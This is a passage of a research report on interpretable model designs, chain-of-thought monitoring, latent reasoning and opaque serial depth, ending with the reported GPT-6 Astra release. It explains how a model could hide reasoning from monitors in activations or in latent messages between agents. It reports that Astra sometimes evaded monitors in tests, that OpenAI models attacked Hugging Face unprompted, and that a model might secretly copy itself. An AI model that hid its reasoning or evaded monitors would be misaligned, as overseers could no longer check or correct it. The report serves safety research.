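The six other base models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 6 points, or 11 per cent, behind. Llama 2 and DeepSeek lower that average considerably, and without them the gap is about 11 points. The gap is also wider among instruction-following versions, where the other models average 45.4. All of these models date from 2023 to early 2025, so even matching them would leave Steerling-8B far behind the leading models of 2026.

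An ordinary model trained with so little compute would probably have scored lower too, so these gaps do not measure how much the interpretable design lowers scores. The models also differ in their training data and methods, which can affect scores a great deal. Steerling-8B did poorly at first, partly because its training text contained little mathematics or code and partly because the team masked too many words late in training. A shorter second stage of training that corrected these problems raised its average by 10 points on a similar set of tests, which is more than its current gap from the average of the six. The comparison is therefore consistent with the interpretable design lowering scores substantially or not at all. Settling the question would require an eight-billion-parameter model with the same data, compute and training methods but no concept module.

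Madsen and colleagues ran that kind of comparison on smaller models, training the same architectures with and without the concept module. They found that the module slightly changed the rate at which models improve with compute, and conclude that the resulting loss in performance does not grow with scale. This is better evidence because the models being compared share the same data and methods.

However, the largest models without concepts used only about 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations in training, and Steerling-8B used 760 times as many. The rates of improvement are also hard to interpret because the concept library is the same size in every model. The concept module therefore makes up 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at the greatest disadvantage, so the models with concepts appear to improve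 unusually fast as they grow. The results suggest that the disadvantage of using concepts shrinks with size over the range tested, but they don't show how much of it remains at eight billion parameters.

Labelling a trillion tokens also adds an expense that benchmark scores don't reflect. Later developers could reuse the labels, but only if the same concepts suited their purposes.

### Separating the shared stream

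In the Dual-Stream Transformer, Kerce and Fox split the residual stream, to which every component normally writes, into two. Attention, which moves information between tokens, writes only to one stream, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, write only to the other. Components can still read the sum of both streams, but a researcher can tell which kind of component produced a given value.

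Kerce and Fox also limited how attention heads combine their information. Their models have six heads and represent each token with 516 numbers. In an ordinary transformer of this size, the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs has 516 × 516 entries, or about 266,000. The recommended version of the new design uses one number for each pair of heads, so the matrix has only 36 entries and a person can read it as a small table. The strictest version keeps the heads, and the corresponding parts of the feed-forward layers, entirely separate.

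Making the model easier to interpret raised its validation loss, the average error in predicting text held back from training. The loss rose from 2.42 to 2.48 (2.5 per cent) with the recommended mixing and to 2.62 (about 8 per cent) with full separation.

The baseline for these figures already had the split stream, so they don't include the penalty for splitting it, which was about 3 per cent in a separate experiment. The total for the recommended design is therefore probably closer to 6 per cent, but this sum is approximate because the two experiments used different vocabularies and training lengths.

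A matrix that keeps six heads separate has only a sixth as many weights as an ordinary one, so the restricted models were also smaller. Making them wider might recover some of the lost performance.

Some changes of this kind made the model worse, but increasing the number of heads from 4 to 16, while keeping the total width the same, made the heads' attention patterns much more distinct and slightly reduced the loss, from 2.86 to 2.80.

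Kerce and Fox trained these models, which have at most 29 million parameters, on school teaching materials using a single graphics card. Their evidence for interpretability is also indirect. Removing the attention stream from a trained model raised the loss by 36 per cent, while removing the other stream raised it by 9.5 per cent. This shows that the streams carry different information, but not that a person can understand either.

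### Replacing attention or simplifying a layer

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces standard attention with 32 channels that carry information between tokens. Each channel has a "prototype", a list of numbers learned during training, and a token writes mainly to the channels whose prototypes it resembles. Each channel keeps a running average of what it receives, with less weight on older tokens, and later tokens read from the channels whose prototypes they resemble.

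If unrelated meanings enter the same channel, the average blurs them, which pushes each channel to specialise. Yordanov and colleagues found prototypes that match concepts people can name, such as "woman". They could also change the model's behaviour on a concept by editing its prototype, with little effect on other predictions.

The largest version had a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for an ordinary transformer of the same width and depth. Perplexity is another measure of prediction error, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The averaging that encourages specialisation also limits how much the model can retain. In smaller versions that handled texts of 2,048 tokens, perplexity was 83.0, compared with 61.9 for the ordinary model.

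However, the Prototype Transformer's computing needs grow in proportion to the length of the text, while those of standard attention grow with its square. An AI judge also preferred the Prototype Transformer's writing to the ordinary transformer's, so the difference in quality may be smaller than perplexity indicates.

Bilinear layers are a simpler change, limited to the feed-forward part of a transformer. Many current models use gated layers, which multiply two sets of values together after passing one of them through a non-linear function. A bilinear layer leaves out that function and computes (xW) × (xV), where x is the input, W and V are matrices of weights, and × multiplies matching entries. Every output is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs, so a researcher can work out exactly how each pair of inputs affects each output from the weights alone.

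This advantage fades as layers accumulate. Two bilinear layers in a row can multiply up to four inputs together, and ten can multiply up to 1,024. A transformer also needs attention between these layers, and standard attention uses softmax, which has no such simple form.

### Comparing the costs

Most of these projects compared models of the same width and depth rather than models trained with the same compute. Madsen and colleagues found that the loss of ordinary left-to-right models is proportional to C<sup>−0.06</sup>, where C is the training compute, which allows a rough conversion from loss to compute. By this estimate, a model whose loss is 2.5 per cent higher than another's needs about 1.5 times the compute to match it.

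| Design | Largest scale tested | Compared with | Measured cost | Extra compute to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | Dense model of equal ability | – | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Dual-Stream, recommended mixing | 29 million parameters | Same width, stream already split | Loss 2.5% higher | About 1.5 times |
| Dual-Stream, fully separate heads | 29 million parameters | Same width, stream already split | Loss about 8% higher | About 3.5 times |
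| Prototype Transformer | 12 layers, 512 numbers per token | Same width and depth | Perplexity 14% higher | About 2 times |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Other developers' models | Average score 6 points lower | Unknown |

The conversions for the Dual-Stream and Prototype Transformers are only a guide, because the curve comes from different models and different text. Still, they suggest that these designs lose far less efficiency than sparse weights do. The designs also reveal less, since a split stream only narrows down where a value came from, while a circuit of nine connections explains a behaviour completely.

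*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, an April 2026 survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues, found a similar pattern across many other designs. It concludes that researchers have tested most of them only at small or moderate scale. Models that must base every prediction on a fixed list of concepts often lose accuracy, because the list leaves out information the task requires. Developers usually respond by adding a side channel, like ε in Steerling-8B, which restores performance but lets part of the computation bypass the concepts. The survey also describes a model that replaces smooth activation functions with ReLU to help separate its features, so a developer who wants interpretability may sometimes make the same choice as one who wants formal verification.

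Some researchers deny that there has to be a trade-off at all. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, call it "an artefact of model design" and report that language models built according to their theory matched equivalent opaque ones. They set three conditions for an interpretable model:

- The model and its user must mean the same thing by each concept.
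- The concepts alone must determine the output.
- The model must combine the concepts in ways the user can follow.

Steerling-8B does not fully meet the second condition, because ε can change the output while the concepts stay the same. The result from Barbiero and colleagues is evidence that interpretability doesn't always reduce performance. But the difficulty of scaling up sparse models shows that a design that preserves performance at one size could still reduce it in a larger model that handles more varied tasks.

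### Have better scores led to better safety findings?

There is little evidence of this so far. The closest example is a fault that the OpenAI team found by studying a circuit. The model had to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another list. The circuit produces a signal at each opening bracket, averages the signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

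The team used this to predict two kinds of mistake. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model use two brackets where one is correct. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model use one bracket where two are correct. Both predictions were right. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so studying an interpretable model revealed a weakness in models that weren't designed to be interpretable.

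Matching brackets is much simpler than deception. Gao and colleagues chose which three circuits to study closely because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and other parts they left out of their description have another 1,217. They doubt they could have traced the circuit without examples of the task, and people investigating an unsafe model will often not know which behaviour to look for.

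The OpenAI team has suggested how to apply sparse circuits to frontier models. A developer would train a sparse model alongside the frontier model on a narrow set of situations, such as those involving deception or refusals, with "bridges" trained to translate between the two models' activations. In an early test with four-layer models, the team changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a text. Translating that change into the dense model made it much more likely to close the text with the other mark. The team thinks the method could provide evidence for safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That would depend on the two models reaching their answers in the same way, which a successful edit to one feature only partly shows.

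Users can strengthen or suppress the concepts they find in Steerling-8B. With this direct control, the finished model scored 1.25 out of 2 for expressing a given concept and 1.06 out of 2 for fluency. An earlier version that received the concept in its prompt scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for fluency, so direct control had a stronger effect but produced less fluent writing.

Madsen and colleagues also use four main measures of interpretability, including whether the model recognises the labelled concepts and how much of each prediction passes through them. None of these measures shows whether the model is safe. The named concepts are mostly topics, which are a poor guide to intentions. A fraud concept could become active when the model helps someone recognise a scam, and stay inactive while the model misleads a user about something else.

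A score can also improve without anyone understanding the model better. When the team removed ε from the smaller version of Steerling, the share of each prediction attributed to concepts automatically rose to 100 per cent, because all the information then had to pass through them. Gao and colleagues warn in their survey that common measures such as sparsity do not reliably show whether people can understand a model. A more direct test would be to plant the same hidden fault in an interpretable model and an ordinary one, and compare how often investigators find it in the same time.

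## How does monitoring written reasoning limit the choice of architecture?

Chain-of-thought monitoring covers only the reasoning that a model writes down. An ordinary transformer has to write some of it down when a problem takes enough steps, because of the way its layers connect. Newer designs remove this need, and some improve accuracy or save computing power. A developer who wants to rely on monitoring may have to reject these designs, or use a smaller model that reasons for longer.

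### Why long reasoning passes through text

Suppose a transformer has 60 layers, which it runs in order for each token. Each layer can use only what lower layers computed for the current token and earlier ones. If layer 40 computes a result, layer 41 can use it for the current token and later ones, but layer 1 cannot. A chain of reasoning inside the model can therefore pass through at most 60 layers, however long the text is.

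To continue computing beyond layer 60, the model has to write a token, which becomes part of the next input and is processed from layer 1. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token carries at most 16 bits of information, whereas the last layer's output can consist of thousands of numbers.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations base an argument for monitoring on this limit:

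1. The most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to outside computers, probably require long planning in which each step depends on the last.
2. A transformer cannot plan at such length without writing intermediate results as text.
3. Models learn language by imitating people, so they tend to use words with their normal meanings.
4. A monitor that reads the text can therefore see at least some of the planning.

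The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in monitoring written reasoning. Some harmful actions need little planning, especially if people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. A model could write harmless-looking reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its activations. Heavy training on reaching correct answers might make the text drift from readable English. And as models learn to do more within their layers, they will need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks.

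Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, which helps a monitor. But they do not need to, and further training could change this behavior. On these tasks, a harmless chain of thought is only weak evidence that the model has no harmful plan.

Transformers were given this structure to speed up training, and it happened to suit monitoring, just as ReLU happened to suit formal verification. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can train on every position in a text at once because no layer has to wait for the final result of the previous token. The structure saves no time when the finished model generates text, because the model must produce one token at a time anyway.

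### Reasoning without words

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, tested a simple alternative at Meta called Coconut. The model feeds the output of its last layer straight back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. This is a form of latent reasoning, multi-step reasoning carried out in a model's internal numbers. The team first trained GPT-2, a small language model, on written solutions. They then replaced the written steps with these fed-back outputs, called "continuous thoughts", starting with the first step and replacing more at each stage.

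The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and two sets of logic puzzles. The third column is for a model whose written steps were removed in the same gradual way but not replaced with continuous thoughts.

| Test | Written reasoning | Coconut | Steps removed, nothing added | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.9 | 34.1 | 21.6 | 16.5 |
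| ProntoQA | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 93.8 |
| ProsQA | 77.5 | 97.0 | 95.5 | 76.7 |

ProsQA requires a model to find a route through a web of made-up categories, many of which lead nowhere. Coconut's 20-point gain over written reasoning on this test probably comes mostly from its gradual training, because the model trained that way without continuous thoughts did almost as well. Hao and colleagues attribute Coconut's success to continuous thoughts, which they say can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one.

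Coconut's continuous thoughts clearly helped on GSM8K, though written reasoning still did better. Coconut's main advantage was that it used about 8 tokens per problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning. It also needed written reasoning during training, and its score fell to 14.4 per cent when it was trained without gradually replacing written steps. On this evidence, a developer who refused the design in 2024 gave up little accuracy, but the tests used GPT-2, which is too small to show what a large model could do with it.

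### Looping, feedback and shared memory

A looped transformer still writes tokens, but passes its data through the same layers several times before each one. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. Two layers run at the start, four repeat in the middle, and two run at the end. With 32 repetitions, the data pass through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. More loops improved the model's scores on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically, until it was using as much computation as a model with 50 billion parameters.

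Looping appeals to developers because they can give a model more time on hard problems without making it larger or finding written solutions to train it on. Geiping and colleagues hope that it can also capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking. Looping has drawbacks even for a developer with no interest in monitoring. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop makes the user wait longer. In standard implementations, the memory needed to store results from earlier tokens also grows in proportion to the number of loops.

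The full-bandwidth transformer from Wang and colleagues writes a token at every step and also sends the last layer's whole output back to layer 1. Its text looks normal to a monitor, but reasoning can continue without being written down, so a reader cannot tell how much of it is missing from the text.

The team trained models with one billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. Feeding back the extra information added less than 1 per cent to the computation for each new token. The models matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. Part of this gain came from additional training computation, because the method passes some of the training text through the model two or three times. In the 400-billion-token runs, this raised training computation by 28 or 50 per cent.

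Even so, the design appears more efficient on some tasks. After training to follow instructions, the best version answered 73.1 per cent of GSM8K problems correctly when it processed each question twice. Ordinary models scored 68.4 per cent when trained on the same number of tokens and 70.1 per cent when trained on a trillion. On HumanEval, a coding test, the new model scored 48.8 per cent, while the ordinary models scored 44.9 and 50.0 per cent respectively.

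Before instruction training, the full-bandwidth models often wrote shorter reasoning when they used the feedback. The effect was weaker afterwards, possibly because the training examples contained reasoning from ordinary models. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model on its own reasoning could preserve the shorter style, which would leave a monitor with less to read.

AI agents can also communicate with each other without text. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which copies of a language model can act as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. The first three reason in continuous thoughts and pass on their KV caches, the stored internal numbers that a transformer uses to refer back to earlier tokens. Only the solver writes anything. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*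 (2026) uses the same arrangement. Each agent adds its own input and reasoning to the cache it inherits, so the solver draws on the unwritten work of all three earlier agents.

Agents in the system from Zou and colleagues were up to 14.6 per cent more accurate than agents that exchanged text and at least four times as fast, and they produced 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens. But on an easy set of science questions, one of the models did slightly worse than with text, scoring 98.8 per cent compared with 99.1.

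The method works on existing models without retraining, and the team used freely available Qwen and Llama models. A company could therefore add opaque communication to a model whose developer had kept its reasoning in text. The right architecture protects monitoring only if the people who deploy the model also keep messages between agents readable.

### How to measure opaque serial depth

These designs allow very different amounts of unwritten reasoning. A model that loops twice is much closer to an ordinary transformer than one that takes a thousand latent steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed measuring the difference by opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can perform without passing through an interpretable step such as text.

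Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the model down into basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a function like ReLU to one number. They do this rather than count layers, which would be simpler, because a layer can contain one operation or many. They count operations that can happen at the same time as one, but count them separately if one has to wait for another.

Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

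1. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU. This takes two steps.
2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (one step), adds them up in pairs (two steps) and applies ReLU (one step). This takes four steps.
3. The output multiplies four values by weights (one step) and adds them up in pairs (two steps). This takes three steps.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers to eight neurons would raise it only to 11, because adding eight numbers in pairs takes one more step than adding four. A third hidden layer of four neurons would raise it to 13. Depth therefore grows slowly with a network's width, but in proportion to its number of layers.

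In a language model that reasons in text, the count of steps restarts at each token. The formal definition uses the circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function in the fewest steps. Size is limited because an enormous lookup table could replace almost any computation with a few steps. Finding the circuit with the fewest steps is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds.

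For Google's Gemma 3 family, the bounds on depth range from 4,490 steps for the one-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high. Its context limit of 131,072 tokens adds only 340 steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds, though its results for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than their hand calculations. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token (in this case, 11 billion of 91 billion). The program gave a depth of 4,096 for this model, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones, but this example had only 28 layers, which may explain much of the difference.

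Bigger differences appear when the architecture changes. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values that represent each token, T is the number of tokens, and K is the number of latent reasoning steps.

| Architecture | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | K × L × (log T + log D) |
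| Opaque memory that the model repeatedly reads and rewrites | No limit based on L, T and D |

In a transformer, doubling the length of the text adds only about one step per layer to the depth of the computation. A recurrent network passes an internal summary from each token to the next, so for long texts its depth grows in proportion to the length. Each step in a latent chain of thought adds the depth of a full pass through the model. With an opaque memory, the chain of computation can continue from one conversation to another, so its depth depends on how often the model has updated the memory.

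Wang and colleagues write that their full-bandwidth design adds no total depth when it generates text, because any transformer that writes T tokens runs its L layers T times in sequence. They are right, but the design can add opaque depth. In an ordinary transformer, readable text interrupts the chain of computation after every L layers, whereas in theirs an unreadable chain can run through all T × L. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want models with high total depth, so that they can solve hard problems, and low opaque depth, so that people can follow how they solve them.

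### Judging depth before training

The result depends heavily on which steps count as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google model that revises many tokens at once. It reports a depth of either 28.6 or 1.1 times that of the equivalent ordinary model, depending on whether the intermediate states are treated as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging a step by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step's output, or by considering what the developers trained the step to produce.

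Testing requires a finished model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore developed the other approach at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They count a step as readable if it meets three conditions:

- Its output started out as an imitation of material people can understand, such as text, computer code or images.
- It can produce only tokens whose meanings came from that early training, apart from a few with a defined purpose, such as marking the end of a text.
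- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats those tokens as a completely different kind of data.

Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer fail the second condition because they pass on lists of numbers as well as, or instead of, tokens. A model that reasons in invented tokens with no connection to human language also fails it. The third condition closes a loophole by ruling out models trained to encode their activations as English words, which would look readable but would only be a code for the internal numbers.

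Sheffield and colleagues also rule out training that backpropagates through a step to make that step's output more useful to later layers. Coconut's training does this with continuous thoughts. Ordinary models pick a single token at each step, which blocks this kind of adjustment.

A developer can check all of this from the architecture, the training plan and the intended use, before paying for a large training run. The main alternative is to test what a model can do without writing any reasoning. This is closer to what a safety team wants to know, but it can be done only after training, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities.

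For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth = L × (4 log<sub>2</sub> d + log<sub>2</sub> S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of values that represent each token, and S is the maximum length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are rounded up. A model with L = 60, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. The table shows how various changes would affect this depth.

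| Change to the model | Depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| Double the maximum text length | 5,220 |
| Double the width | 5,400 |
| Double the number of layers | 10,320 |
| Run all the layers four times per token | 20,640 |
| Take 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 5,160,000 |

The two organisations' figures are not directly comparable. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's 4,490. They count any operation on two 32-bit numbers as a single step, so one of their steps can cover several of Google DeepMind's.

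### How far ordinary models are from latent ones

Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000. Among these models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If that pattern continues and training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will increase by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years. A developer who ran every layer twice would double depth immediately.

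Models that take hundreds of latent steps are much deeper than today's models, so a developer could set a depth limit that allows years of normal growth and still excludes Coconut-style reasoning at scale. Looped transformers are harder to classify. Looping 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as an ordinary model with 120 layers, so rejecting every looped design would exclude some that are no deeper than conventional ones. How to classify looped designs was part of the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

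Small details of a looped model can also affect monitoring. Geiping and colleagues describe a way to save memory by sharing stored results between loops. Sheffield and colleagues warn that this can let an early loop use what a later loop computed for a previous token. Reasoning could then continue from token to token without passing through text, and its depth would grow with the length of the text. A developer might weaken monitoring this way while only trying to save memory.

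### What the depth figure misses

Low depth does not guarantee readable reasoning. Redwood's figure stays the same if training turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, or if a developer penalises long reasoning or trains the model to do several written steps in a single pass. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because nobody can know before training how readable the text will be. They also worry that a rule requiring clean English would encourage developers to train the text to look good, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

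A model with high depth might still write its plans down. Sheffield and colleagues expect such a model to stop doing so more easily, because ordinary training can discourage visible signs of bad intentions and the model could do the same reasoning without writing it down. This prediction is plausible, but most of the models it concerns do not exist yet. Training otherwise similar models at several depths and comparing how often monitors caught them misbehaving would provide stronger evidence.

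The figure can also be too high. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually large depth because each of its 61 layers runs a repetitive balancing calculation twice. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. But the calculation takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it cannot carry out dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that developers explain such exceptions case by case. Another model, Kimi-K3, gets its extra depth from a form of attention that carries information forward in an internal state. But they consider that somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

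Depth is also a poor measure of how many agents are working together, though it does count a chain of agents that pass opaque memory from one to the next. Suppose a company has latent-reasoning agents that send each other written messages, and then lets thousands of them share internal numbers instead. The longest chain might hardly change, although far more of the work would be hidden from a monitor. To detect this, Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation that a group of connected models can do without exchanging readable text.

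### Using a smaller model for longer

Monitoring can also affect the choice of model size, even among ordinary transformers. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI investigated this in its December 2025 study by training a series of models with initial training computation that varied by a factor of 100. The larger models had more and wider layers. OpenAI then trained every model further on the same set of mathematics, science and coding problems.

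The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared its average score on three capability tests with how easy it was to monitor. They measured monitorability with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some evaluations, they changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could find evidence of the change in the chain of thought. In others, they asked the monitor to identify which method the model had used to solve a problem, or to predict whether the model had cheated.

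The result was the trade-off mentioned earlier, in which a smaller model that reasons for longer matches a larger one and is easier to monitor, but uses more computation. As a made-up example, if the smaller model used a quarter of the computation per token but wrote eight times as many tokens, each answer would take twice as much computation. The developer could instead use that extra computation to let the larger model reason for longer, which OpenAI found would give slightly better capability but worse monitorability. Choosing the smaller model therefore means using more computation and giving up that slight gain in capability.

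This is the most direct measurement so far of what a developer gives up by choosing a model's size for monitorability. It does not show why size matters, because depth and width increased together and either could be responsible. One medium-sized model also did not fit the trend. The capability tests resembled the problems used in training, and on less familiar tasks a small model might fall further behind, so a developer who chose one would give up more. Every model in the series reasoned in text, so the study cannot show how much monitorability a developer would lose by switching to latent reasoning.

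Developers have less demanding options to try first. Letting the same model reason for longer generally made it easier to monitor. Asking follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of that benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before answering the follow-up. A company could ask follow-up questions only in suspicious cases to limit the extra computation. However, OpenAI tested only a few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary.

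OpenAI wrote that as models improve and take on more important work, developers may need to accept the drawbacks of a smaller model to deploy them safely. This shows that the company was considering monitorability as a reason to choose one model over another, but not that it had yet given up a larger model for that reason.

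## What happened when developers released models with new reasoning architectures?

Two models released in 2026 can do part of their reasoning in a form that does not appear in their finished text. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reportedly runs some of its layers more than once for each token. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, released in June, revises a whole block of text at once and passes numbers as well as words from one revision to the next. Because both are working models rather than proposals, they show how much weight developers gave to monitoring when they had a new architecture ready to use.

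### The report about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for the looped transformer. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. Looping has clear commercial appeal. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, and notes that business customers were complaining about the price of the best models.

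Astra still writes a chain of thought that OpenAI monitors, contrary to Kahn's description of the final answer as the only readable text that a looped transformer produces. The loops let Astra do more computation between written tokens.

Several AI safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood Research's paper on serial depth, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. According to Kahn, several experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

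The news was more sensitive because several of OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Fortune that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about chain-of-thought monitoring. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper that asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring. Pachocki and several colleagues did not deny that Astra used looping, but said OpenAI had limited its use so that the model's reasoning would stay legible.

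Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Five days after the report, Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026).

### What "within a factor of two" allows

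As evidence, Pachocki wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's leading model of 2023. When the news site Transformer asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post.

A model can loop many of its layers and stay within that limit. If a 60-layer model runs its middle 40 layers twice, each token passes through 100 layers, about 1.7 times as many as in an ordinary 60-layer model. If Pachocki's figure is right, though, it rules out long chains of latent reasoning, which would multiply the depth far more. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, concludes from the figure that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning.

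The figure is less informative about why Astra might be harder to monitor than the models just before it. "Within a factor of two" covers a range from half to twice GPT-4's depth. Astra would be four times as deep as GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor OpenAI compares it with, if Sol were at the bottom of that range and Astra at the top.

The measured depth also depends on the counting method. Google DeepMind and Redwood gave the smallest Gemma 3 model depths that differed by more than a factor of two. This matters less for a ratio between two models if the same method produced both numbers.

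A model's depth limits how many steps it can take in a row without writing anything down, but not how much it achieves in those steps. A better-trained model with the same depth as GPT-4 may solve in one pass a problem for which GPT-4 needed a page of working.

### The fall in monitorability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid its monitors in adversarial tests.

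The company saw no evidence that Astra hides a second line of reasoning in ordinary-looking text. It takes this as a sign that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the earlier argument that long reasoning has to pass through text. But which tasks need little reasoning changes as models improve.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it appeared to behave better. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor that raised those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could be due to the monitor missing more misaligned behaviour in Astra. Evidence from the models' actions alone would therefore be more convincing.

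OpenAI also extended its monitoring to check for misaligned behaviour whenever an outside customer's copy of Astra uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It says that these checks take significant computing power. This assurance burden recurs with every use but does not change the model's architecture. OpenAI adds that the results show a need for auditing methods that do not depend on a model's chain of thought.

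### Was the architecture to blame?

Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". On this view, Astra writes down less of its reasoning because it is more capable, and an equally capable ordinary transformer would also write down less.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes a similar position in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), which published a translation, Raschka accepts that monitorability fell but sees no evidence that looping caused it. He argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less intermediate reasoning. He gives the example of the GPT-5.6 family, in which Luna used 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concluded that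 Sol was harder to interpret.

However, shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation. When the two models wrote about the same amount, Astra was still less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. This does not show that looping was responsible. Astra could be doing more work without writing it down because of its loops, or because better training lets it do more in each pass.

Critics have looked instead at no-CoT capability, or what a model can do without writing out any reasoning before it answers. Researchers often express this as a time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes, which would be a marked acceleration over the earlier trend. The post stresses that its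 methods are rough. Astra scored too close to the maximum on some tests to give a meaningful estimate, and reliable figures will need longer tasks.

A new architecture that added capability would be expected to produce a jump above the trend, but so could a change in the training data or contamination, where test questions or their answers appear in the text a model was trained on. A model can reproduce memorized answers without any reasoning, written or unwritten.

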